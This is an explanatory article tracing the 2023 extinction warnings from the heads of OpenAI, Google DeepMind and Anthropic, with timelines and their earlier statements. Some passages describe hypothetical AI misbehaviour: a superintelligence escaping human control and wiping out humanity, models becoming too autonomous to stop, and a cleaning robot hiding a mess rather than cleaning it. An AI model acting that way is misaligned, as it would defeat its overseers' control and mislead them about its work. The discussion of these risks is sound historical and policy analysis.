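# Why AI company leaders warned of human extinction together in 2023

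## What did AI company leaders say about extinction in 2023, and in what order?

In 2023 the heads of three artificial intelligence companies said publicly that the technology they were building might threaten humanity. Their best-known warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by all three, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In all, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Roose found the industry's position unusual because many of the people giving the warning were also racing to build the technology faster than their competitors.

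The three companies were the main frontier labs of the time, the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that had passed 100 million users by early February 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI unit, was led by Demis Hassabis, who was already well known among scientists for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Dario Amodei quit OpenAI and founded Anthropic, the youngest of the three, in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic later raised billions from Amazon and Google.

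These men were mostly warning about two kinds of AI that did not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do practically any mental task a person can, and superintelligence would be far more capable than that.

### Three strengths of warning

In 2023, "AI risk" could mean anything from a biased chatbot to human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that even "doom" is ambiguous, since some people who estimate its probability mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An account of why company leaders warned of extinction therefore needs to keep those warnings separate from weaker statements.

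The weakest kind of warning is a call for caution, in which the speaker says that AI carries real risks and that somebody should act, but names no outcome that would affect a whole society. In a warning of catastrophe, which is stronger, the speaker names such an outcome, such as mass deaths or a disaster for civilisation, but not the end of humanity. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could end humanity.

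The phrase "existential risk" doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it covers both extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as lasting subjugation. A speaker who uses it therefore commits to a little less than one who says "extinction". Statements that use the phrase count below as extinction warnings but are marked "existential".

These were the main statements and meetings of 2023, in order, from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 model to the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park.

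| Date | Who, and where | Whose occasion | What they said or did | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI | Its own | Released GPT-4 | None (starting point) |
| Late March | More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, few from the frontier labs | Joint text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Asked for a six-month halt to training the largest models (the "pause letter") | Catastrophe |
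| 4 May | Altman and Amodei, with the heads of Google and Microsoft, at the White House | Government invitation | Agreed that safeguards needed more work | Caution |
| 16 May | Altman, US Senate | Government invitation | AI "can go quite wrong"; asked for regulation | Caution |
| 22 May | Altman and two colleagues, OpenAI's website | OpenAI's own | "Possibility of existential risk" from superintelligence | Extinction ("existential") |
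| 24 May | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, Downing Street | Government invitation, joint text | Discussed "existential threats" with the prime minister | Extinction ("existential") |
| 30 May | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, CAIS website | Joint text from CAIS | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Extinction |
| 10 July | Amodei, Fortune conference in Utah | Interviewer's question | Existential risk is the far end of the long-term danger | Extinction ("existential") |
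| 21 July | Amodei, with executives from six other companies, at the White House | Government invitation | Made voluntary safety commitments | Caution |
| 25 July | Amodei, US Senate | Government invitation | AI could soon help many more people carry out large biological attacks | Catastrophe |
| 6 October | Amodei, *The Logan Bartlett Show* | Podcast interview | 10 to 25 percent chance of a disaster for civilisation | Catastrophe |
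| By 24 October | Hassabis, the Guardian | Newspaper interview | Treat AI risk as seriously as climate change | Extinction ("existential", in the newspaper's paraphrase) |
| 24 October | Hassabis, Toronto | Hosts' public event | Do not "move fast and break things" with AI | Caution |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies, Bletchley Park | UK government | Held a summit on AI safety | None (end point) |

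The pause letter provided context for the warnings that AI company leaders made later. It referred to "profound risks to society and humanity", as Goudarzi (2023) recalled in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But the letter came mostly from people other than those leaders, and Roose noted that few of its signatures were from the leading labs.

### From the White House to the extinction statement

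On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of four AI companies. President Joe Biden dropped by and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023). The White House readout (2023) lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention extinction. The group then discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to test those systems, and how to protect them from attackers.

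Roose writes that Hassabis attended the meeting, but the official list of participants does not include him. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, represented Google, and Satya Nadella represented Microsoft. So only two of the three men who would sign the extinction statement 26 days later were there, and it is unlikely that the three agreed on a common position at this meeting.

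Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He told the senators, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for regulation. He didn't say in that sentence what going wrong would look like. Pichai was asking for rules too, and by 23 May *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments* (Prakash, 2023) had covered the two men's appeals as one story.

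The first text to go further was OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman published on 22 May with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They gave their warning in a single sentence: "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." They cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as precedents, but did not explain how a superintelligence would cause the disaster or estimate its probability.

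Most of the post is about what to do. Altman and his colleagues wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either through a joint project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast the capability of the best systems could grow each year. They also wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. Any AI project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept its inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of this, and individual countries could follow. The agency would focus on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say. The three men called the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe an open research question.

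They also said that existing systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licences or audits. This placed the danger in future systems, not in the product OpenAI was selling. The position is consistent with either sincere belief or careful lobbying.

On 30 May, Goudarzi asked why people were still building AI if they were so afraid of it. Altman and his co-authors had already given two reasons in OpenAI's post. They expected superintelligence to make the world much better, and they thought stopping it would be risky and very hard because costs were falling every year and more developers were joining in. They wrote that a halt would need something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

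Two days after the post, all three chiefs met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his science secretary, Chloe Smith, at Downing Street in London. In a joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as safety measures, voluntary steps by the labs and international cooperation. The chiefs agreed to work closely with Britain's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million of initial funding.

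The American readout of the 4 May meeting doesn't mention existential threats, while the British one of 24 May does. This doesn't necessarily mean that the company leaders changed their minds, because different governments wrote up the two meetings, with different guests and different priorities. The British text was a joint statement, so we can't tell from it whether Sunak or any of the three chief executives raised the subject. But all three were willing to have a milder version of the extinction statement's idea appear in a text issued jointly with them six days before that statement.

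The extinction statement followed on 30 May. The list of signatories began with two scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, followed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely. CAIS, a nonprofit, timed the release to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians expected to discuss AI regulation, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

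### July: pledges and percentages

Amodei made most of the statements that summer. On 10 July, at a Fortune conference in Utah, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risk. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that Amodei sorted the dangers by how far off they were. Bias and misinformation were already present. In a couple of years, models that were better at science, engineering and biology might let people do "very bad things" that they could not do before. Later still, models that act in the world, through a robot or over the internet, might become too autonomous to stop or control, and existential risk was "the extreme end of that". He advised the audience not to "freak out" about this last danger, because it would not happen tomorrow.

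Kahn then asked whether Amodei was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. He did not define "wrong", so the number could refer to any of the three kinds of danger discussed earlier.

Eleven days later the White House announced a set of voluntary commitments. Seven American companies agreed to safeguards meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release, some of which called for oversight by third parties, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported. Of the three chiefs only Amodei came. Brockman stood in for Altman, and Google sent its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, according to Yao (2023), in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, the administration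 announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Meta and Amazon were among the original seven, so a company did not have to share the frontier labs' fear of extinction to sign up. (Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, had stayed off the CAIS list.)

On 25 July, Amodei testified in the Senate. According to the summary of the hearing in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), he said that within two to three years developers would probably build systems that enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. His warning of catastrophe gave a timeframe and was much more specific than anything in the May texts. It also concerned people misusing AI, whereas OpenAI's post had been about superintelligence.

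### The 10 to 25 percent estimate

The most quoted number from that year comes from Amodei's 6 October appearance on The Logan Bartlett Show, in the episode *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). He put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at "somewhere between 10% and 25%". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) has the fullest record of his wording.

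He then said that the number adds the risk of something going wrong with the model itself to the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations or nation states. It would therefore include a war or terrorist attack that AI made possible, even if most of humanity survived. The number is a probability of catastrophe, so the probability of extinction must be smaller, but he didn't say by how much.

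The distinction got lost quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists the figure among estimates of human extinction through loss of control, with a note in brackets that it covers intentional misuse. Miotti is more careful and calls it the chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe". The technology newsletter Newcomer was also more careful. Its *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* quoted Amodei's own words within two weeks of the podcast, although the title suggested extinction.

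Amodei introduced the estimate with the words "I've often said", and the range overlaps heavily with the one he had given Kahn in July. His phrasing in October 2023 was memorable, but its date is therefore probably weak evidence of when he came to believe the estimate.

### The approach to Bletchley

Hassabis said more in a Guardian interview in the last days before the summit, which OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis* excerpts. He said the world should take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". The newspaper summarized the dangers he had in mind as ranging from help with bioweapons to the existential threat from superintelligent systems. He wanted an international body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments. His position was milder than the statements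 made in May, because climate change is a gentler comparison than nuclear war and a panel that assesses evidence has far less power than the inspectorate Altman had proposed.

In Toronto on 24 October, Hassabis urged developers to use the scientific method and drop the Silicon Valley habit of moving fast and fixing things afterwards. He also complained that the hype about AI was "a little bit out of control" and that the field felt like "the wild west", according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023). His complaint about hype suggests that he wasn't trying to frighten his audience, although he may also have been criticising competitors.

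By then campaigners were using the company leaders' words against them. Miotti wrote *Taking control*, whose current version is dated 2025, to influence the governments about to meet at Bletchley. *Taking control* relies on the three company leaders' signatures and Amodei's estimate to argue that there is a risk of extinction. It also asks for measures none of them had offered, including a global cap on the computing power used to train a model. The summit's topics included "responsible capabilities scaling", under which companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and decide how to respond. Anthropic had proposed a policy of this kind. Miotti thought it wholly inadequate for a risk of extinction, because each company would set its own limits and could break them if it judged a competitor to be more dangerous.

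### Who set the occasions

Excluding GPT-4, the pause letter and the summit, there are eleven entries. Governments provided the occasion for five of them (the White House twice, the Senate twice and Downing Street once), interviewers and event hosts for four, and CAIS for one. A company chief created the occasion himself only once, with OpenAI's post of 22 May. The eleven warnings were clearly not eleven independent decisions to raise the alarm. The three men also gave other interviews in these months, so the count covers the main public moments, not every remark.

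The extinction warnings came closer together than the other statements. Three of the five came within nine days, from 22 to 30 May, and two of those were joint texts that all three CEOs endorsed. According to the table, Amodei gave no extinction warning on his own until Kahn asked him in July, and Hassabis gave none on his own until October.

Among the eleven statements, the word "extinction" appears only in the CAIS sentence, which the three chiefs signed together. In their own words, they said "existential", "catastrophically wrong" or "quite wrong". Sutskever, one rank below the chiefs at OpenAI, used the word without CAIS, writing in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes the passage.

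Four explanations could account for this pattern, and more than one may be true. First, the same new evidence, especially about what the latest models could do, may have changed the three men's beliefs at about the same time. Second, each may have spoken because he faced less ridicule or blame once others did, whether he was finally saying what he already believed or only repeating his peers. Third, governments, a nonprofit and interviewers put the same question to the same few people in the same few weeks, which would explain the timing without any change in belief or courage. Fourth, commercial interest may have played a part, if warnings about future systems gave the leading labs influence over the rules, or led to rules that their competitors would find harder to meet.

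## Had the same leaders said this before spring 2023?

Some of them had already said it in stronger words. Sam Altman published an extinction warning in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, gave one in 2011. Hassabis and Dario Amodei had also worried about the dangers of AI for years, but their best-known public statements before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 were milder.

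### Legg's interview of 2011

In 2011 Legg answered emailed questions from a member of LessWrong, a discussion site where many readers already worried about AI. The member was writing to experts to find out how seriously academics took the subject. Legg gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

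The questioner also asked how likely it was that badly made AI would lead to human extinction. Legg replied that it depended on the definition. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. This was an extinction warning from the founder of a frontier lab, twelve years before he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

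Two of his other answers suggest why someone with these beliefs might not have campaigned on them. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he called raising it a double-edged sword, because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He also expected serious study of AGI risk to stay on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes.

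Talk of AGI and its risks was long considered fringe. TIME reported in a 2023 profile that Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, used to raise the subject with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found it "completely bonkers". Legg said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two scientists who would head the list of signatories in May 2023, had both thought his forecast for human-level AI "pretty crazy" until they changed their minds that year. This is Legg's own recollection, and it concerns his dates more than his fear of extinction, but it does show that he expected ridicule from the most respected people in his field.

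### Hassabis in private and in public

Hassabis seems to have spoken about the dangers early, mostly to people he was doing business with. Musk (2024) alleges in *Complaint*, the filing that began his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Hassabis emphasised AI's potential dangers to him in 2012, when they met at SpaceX's factory in California. Musk had a reason to tell the story this way, because he was trying to show that his own fear was long-standing and sincere, but he could have shown that without crediting a competitor.

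Alan Eustace, a former Google executive who led the company's scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013, gives a similar account in TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023). He said Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's long-term implications for society before anyone invented it. Hassabis said he turned down a larger offer from Facebook partly because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical "red lines".

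The best evidence is an email, because Hassabis wrote it at the time and did not expect the public to read it. He sent it to Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it. Hassabis objected to the interviews in which Musk, Altman and their colleagues had praised open-source AI. He wrote that this approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world.

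By early 2016 Hassabis was pressing an argument about human extinction on a competitor, Musk, by sending him a link to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) argues that if researchers publish everything they learn, the least careful developer decides how fast AI advances. If AI then goes from below human ability to far above it very quickly, that developer could end up with a machine that nobody can control, and it could destroy the human race. Hassabis wrote that the essay put some of the more obvious points well.

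He also stood to gain if OpenAI published less, because that would have made it less attractive to the researchers it and DeepMind were competing for. Altman had told Musk in December that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined OpenAI. But when Musk forwarded the email to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research leader, Sutskever largely accepted the point, replying that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI.

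In public Hassabis was more restrained. In an interview for the TIME profile, he said AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and he urged his competitors to be more careful. He said some people in the field were like experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He was warning of catastrophe, but he does not mention extinction anywhere in the profile. He also used the line about not "moving fast and breaking things", which he repeated in Toronto the following October.

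TIME published the profile on 12 January 2023, but its reporter later wrote that the conversation took place in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). Hassabis therefore can't have been reacting to ChatGPT's success or to the public alarm that followed it. Altman made a much starker warning in the week the profile was published, but Hassabis had spoken in November, so the shared timing doesn't suggest that they coordinated.

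The profile also gives an example of his caution in practice. DeepMind's ethics board discussed whether to publish Chinchilla, research showing how to get more capable models from the same computing power, because less scrupulous companies could use it. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because, as Hassabis told TIME, "we weren't the only people to know".

### Altman's warning of 2015

Altman wrote the most explicit early warning by any of the three chiefs in 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that funds and advises startups. He opened his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but much less likely to kill everyone.

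He then explained how extinction could come about, which he did not do in any of his main statements of May 2023:

- A superhuman machine wouldn't need to be evil. It would more probably be indifferent to people and pursue some other goal.
- Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and humans are using many of those resources. The machine might therefore wipe humans out on the way, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill.
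- Programs often achieve their goals in ways their authors did not predict, so the authors might not see this coming.
- Progress could look slow and then become very fast, especially if software learned to improve itself.

Much of this follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommended to his readers. Altman wrote that surviving such a machine "may not be possible". He was much less sure about when one would be built. Most people in the field felt it was many years away, and he found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

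In a second part, he asked the US and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He wanted a new agency to watch the companies working on it, required safeguards, and a lot of funding for safety research. He had therefore made much of his 2023 proposal eight years earlier, before he had an AI company to protect. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario [Amodei]".

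The post drew 174 upvotes and no other responses on the blogging site. More people read it than upvoted it, and people in Silicon Valley certainly knew about it, but its audience was technical. Its first sentence probably reached far more people in May 2023, when a senator quoted it back to Altman.

### OpenAI's quieter launch

Within months of the post, Altman was founding a laboratory, and his public message changed. Emails disclosed in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman show some of the reasons.

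On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested something like a Manhattan Project, run so that the technology belonged to the world.

HackerNoon's *Elon Musk alleges OpenAI was a bait and switch scheme* reproduces a court filing in which Musk says that Altman approached him in early March 2015 to help draft an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. In an email of 24 June, Altman proposed delaying "the regulation letter" until the new laboratory was running. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory and suspected that more people would be willing to support the letter once it was out.

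That last remark is unusually direct evidence about safety in numbers. Eight years before he signed the extinction statement, Altman predicted that people unwilling to go first would join a warning once someone else had published it. The email also shows that he was delaying a public call for regulation until he had his own laboratory.

When OpenAI launched in December, its founders were mainly trying to hire. Greg Brockman told Musk he would be comfortable with a stronger message, but that appealing to the researchers they wanted mattered most. Musk wanted the announcement to win over the general public too, and later wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract talent. The opening paragraph they settled on promised to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money, and didn't mention a threat to human survival.

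Altman's interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes, also emphasized who would own AI more than what the AI itself might do. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence. When Levy asked whether this would empower a villain, Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would keep the occasional bad actor in check. He conceded that a single, vastly more powerful AI might go "off the rails". Alexander objected that Altman and Musk kept discussing who would use a superhuman intelligence, as if anyone could control it. Altman almost certainly understood this objection, because he had written in a blog post that year that loss of control was the likelier route to extinction.

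### "Lights out for all of us"

In January 2023, after ChatGPT had made him famous, Altman said the bad case for AI was "like lights out for all of us". Connie Loizos was interviewing him on stage for StrictlyVC, her venture capital newsletter, and someone in the audience had asked for his best and worst cases. He said the best case was so good that he found it hard to imagine. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (2023) has the full answer, and Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* (2023) places the interview late in the week before 18 January.

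This warns of extinction without using the word, two months before GPT-4's release and four months before the CAIS statement. But he immediately qualified it. In the short term he worried more about "accidental misuse" than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He also said that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed a lot about themselves when they described what AGI would be like. He had relied on those thinkers in 2015. He still thought the world needed much more safety work, but he now argued that making AI more capable and making it safer were "almost the same thing", a view that suited his interests as head of a company doing both.

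The remark was a single sentence to a room of investors, but within two weeks, on 26 January, it was in the headline of a Fortune article by Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT ...*.

OpenAI set out its position as a company in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The post acknowledges that some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious, and says OpenAI would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". It warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do "grievous harm to the world", as could a dictatorship with a decisive lead in the technology. It also asks for independent audits, for the most advanced developers to agree at some point to limit how fast they increase computing power, and for governments to have insight into the largest training runs. OpenAI's post of 22 May, *Governance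 of superintelligence*, develops these ideas, so it was not a sudden change of direction.

A company commits itself to less by saying it will act as if a risk is existential than by saying the risk is existential, and the weaker statement raises the question of what the company will do. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI's post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil calls preventing climate change its core value and promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a bit unfair, since OpenAI was describing a technology that did not exist yet, but the post did leave OpenAI to decide when greater caution was needed.

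### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei has the longest record of technical work on safety of the three company leaders. He read drafts of Altman's 2015 post, so he clearly knew the argument that AI could cause human extinction well before he led a company, though he may not have agreed with every line of the post.

In 2016, while at Google, Dario Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the field's standard papers. It is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers did not intend. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it to protect vases, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any. Amodei and his co-authors mentioned the public discussion of superintelligence but set it aside, because they thought researchers could study accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which could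 make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

Leaving extinction out helped the paper reach machine-learning researchers who would otherwise have dismissed it, probably in part by design. But readers of Amodei's most influential early work would not have learned from it that anyone feared human extinction.

Anthropic kept a low profile at first. It trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. On 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4 was released, the company published *Core Views on AI Safety*, its fullest public explanation yet of its fears. Anthropic expected AI to have a very large impact, possibly within a decade, and said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It warned that the results could be catastrophic, either because an AI pursued dangerous goals or because it made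 innocent mistakes when the stakes were high.

The post describes a range of possible scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing methods are already mostly enough to make advanced AI safe. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control an AI much more capable than humans, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario was real. So before GPT-4 was released, it was already warning that catastrophe was a serious possibility, and it had written down what would make it warn more strongly.

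### What the Asilomar signatures show

The nearest thing to a joint warning before 2023 came from a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, which later wrote the pause letter, organised the conference. According to the institute, Hassabis sat on a panel with Musk and Bostrom called "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) reported that the conference had produced a list of 23 principles by the end of the month.

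Principle 21 in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) says that the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", need planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Hassabis signed the principles, and California's legislature named him among the signatories when it endorsed them in 2018.

The signature shows that he was willing to sign a document containing the phrase "existential risks" six years before the CAIS statement, but it doesn't show much more. The principle calls for effort in proportion to a risk's expected impact, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Someone who thinks extinction practically impossible can therefore sign in good conscience and then do nothing about it. The principle is also one of many on a list that includes privacy and shared prosperity. The extinction statement has no such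 condition and no other items, so anyone who signs it is saying that the risk deserves global priority.

### Strength, numbers or audience

It is now possible to compare what the leaders said before GPT-4 with what they endorsed in May 2023.

| Leader | Before 14 March 2023 | May 2023 | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI is the century's top risk; "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of early extinction (2011) | Signed the extinction statement | Slightly weaker |
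| Altman | "Probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence (2015); "lights out for all of us" (January 2023) | Signed; wrote of a "possibility of existential risk" | Slightly weaker |
| Hassabis | Signed a conditional principle on existential risks (2017); warned of deep damage to civilisation (January 2023) | Signed | Stronger |
| Amodei | Set extreme scenarios aside (2016); his company warned of catastrophe (March 2023) | Signed | Stronger |

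Before GPT-4, Altman was the only one of the three chiefs who had clearly warned of extinction publicly and without conditions. By 30 May all three had, though the strongest claims had not become any stronger.

The audience for these warnings grew much larger in 2023. Before then, Legg had written for LessWrong readers, Altman for people in technology, and Amodei for machine-learning researchers. Perrigo recalls that in 2022 even admitting that AGI was possible seemed fringe. A few months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were discussing existential threats with the British prime minister.

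Figures on public attention are incomplete, but they suggest that it rose in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's website lists 5,720 signatures on the Asilomar principles and 31,810 on the pause letter of March 2023, although the principles came out six years earlier. The letter asked for something more dramatic, so the gap reflects more than public interest in AI risk. Pew Research Center polls found that 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life in December 2022, and 52 percent in August 2023. The share had barely changed in the year before December 2022.

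TIME also cites a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 62 percent of Americans were concerned about AI and 21 percent were excited. A single poll can't show that concern rose, and the institute's director argues for halting the development of more powerful AI. None of these polls measures fear of extinction, since people may be concerned about AI for other reasons, such as their jobs.

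### What this does to the imitation account

According to the imitation account, leaders say what their peers say, whatever they believe. It is hard to explain Legg's warning this way, because he gave it when the leading scientists in his field thought his forecasts were crazy. The only people he could have imitated were a small circle on the internet.

Altman is a slightly harder case, because others were already voicing similar fears in 2015. Bostrom's book was recent, and Musk had been calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk now alleges that Altman only pretended to share those fears to get Musk's money and help with recruiting. If that were true, Altman's 2015 post would be calculated imitation.

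The timing gives Musk's theory some support, since Musk says Altman approached him in the same year and the two founded OpenAI together. But Musk is suing Altman, and his theory doesn't fit well with what came later. By January 2023 Altman no longer needed Musk, and he had a popular product. A remark about "lights out" could only make people nervous about it, yet he made the remark in reply to a question he could easily have answered more gently. The simplest reading is that he believed in the danger throughout and emphasised it more or less depending on whom he was talking to.

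The record rules out less for Hassabis and Amodei. Both knew the argument for extinction by 2016 at the latest, and Hassabis pressed it on Musk in private. This fits disclosure, in which people say publicly what they already believe. But a person can know an argument, or even use it against a competitor, without believing its conclusion, and neither man had put a probability on extinction in these earlier statements. They may still have been partly imitating others in how far they went in May 2023.

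Something new could still have happened in 2023. People can believe for years that a technology would be dangerous if anyone built it, and still have no good reason to tell a prime minister. That depends on how soon they expect it, whether anyone will listen, and what they risk by speaking up. Legg's forecast became urgent only because time passed. He kept to 2028 throughout, which was seventeen years away when he gave the interview and five when he signed the extinction statement.

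Altman had long believed that superhuman machine intelligence could end humanity, but by 2023 he thought it might arrive sooner than he had expected. In 2015 he wrote that it was "probably still decades away". In May 2023 he and his OpenAI colleagues thought it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields within ten years.

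## What new evidence did the labs have by spring 2023?

Altman's shorter estimate may have come partly from a model the public had not yet seen. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model. ChatGPT came out three months later using an older model, GPT-3.5, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until 14 March 2023. For about seven months, OpenAI and a few invited outsiders knew roughly what the next generation of AI could do, while everyone else judged the technology by weaker systems.

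The main new evidence therefore reached different people at different times.

| New evidence | Who had it first | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for ChatGPT | OpenAI, from late November 2022 | By early February 2023 |
| GPT-4's abilities | OpenAI, from August 2022, then invited testers and Microsoft | 14 March 2023 |
| Safety tests of GPT-4 | OpenAI and more than 50 outside experts | March 2023, in summary |
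| Microsoft's experiments with GPT-4 | Microsoft's researchers | Late March 2023 |
| Anthropic's biology study | Anthropic and its outside experts, from about January 2023 | 25 July 2023, in outline |

### ChatGPT's spread

The labs probably learned little from ChatGPT about what AI could do. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 announcement that it had trained GPT-3.5 about a year earlier, and Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the spring of 2022. The surprise was how many people wanted to use such a system. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT reached 1 million users in as little as five days. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it reached 100 million in about two months, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

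A product this successful attracts investment and competitors, and both should bring more powerful AI sooner, though popularity alone doesn't make a technology dangerous. The product's success also meant that a warning about AI would now reach people who had used it.

### GPT-4's exam results

GPT-4's best-known result was on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated exam, which put it at about the 90th percentile of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, at about the 10th. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, results also rose from about the 40th percentile to the 88th on the law school admission test, and from the bottom third to the top 1 percent on the semifinal of the US biology olympiad. OpenAI did no special training for these exams. Some of the questions had appeared in the model's training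 data, so OpenAI also ran each exam without them and reported the lower score.

On other tests, GPT-4 did little or no better than GPT-3.5. Its scores did not improve on the advanced high school exams in English language and literature, and its score fell on one high school mathematics contest. It stayed below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on Leetcode, a site for practising coding interviews.

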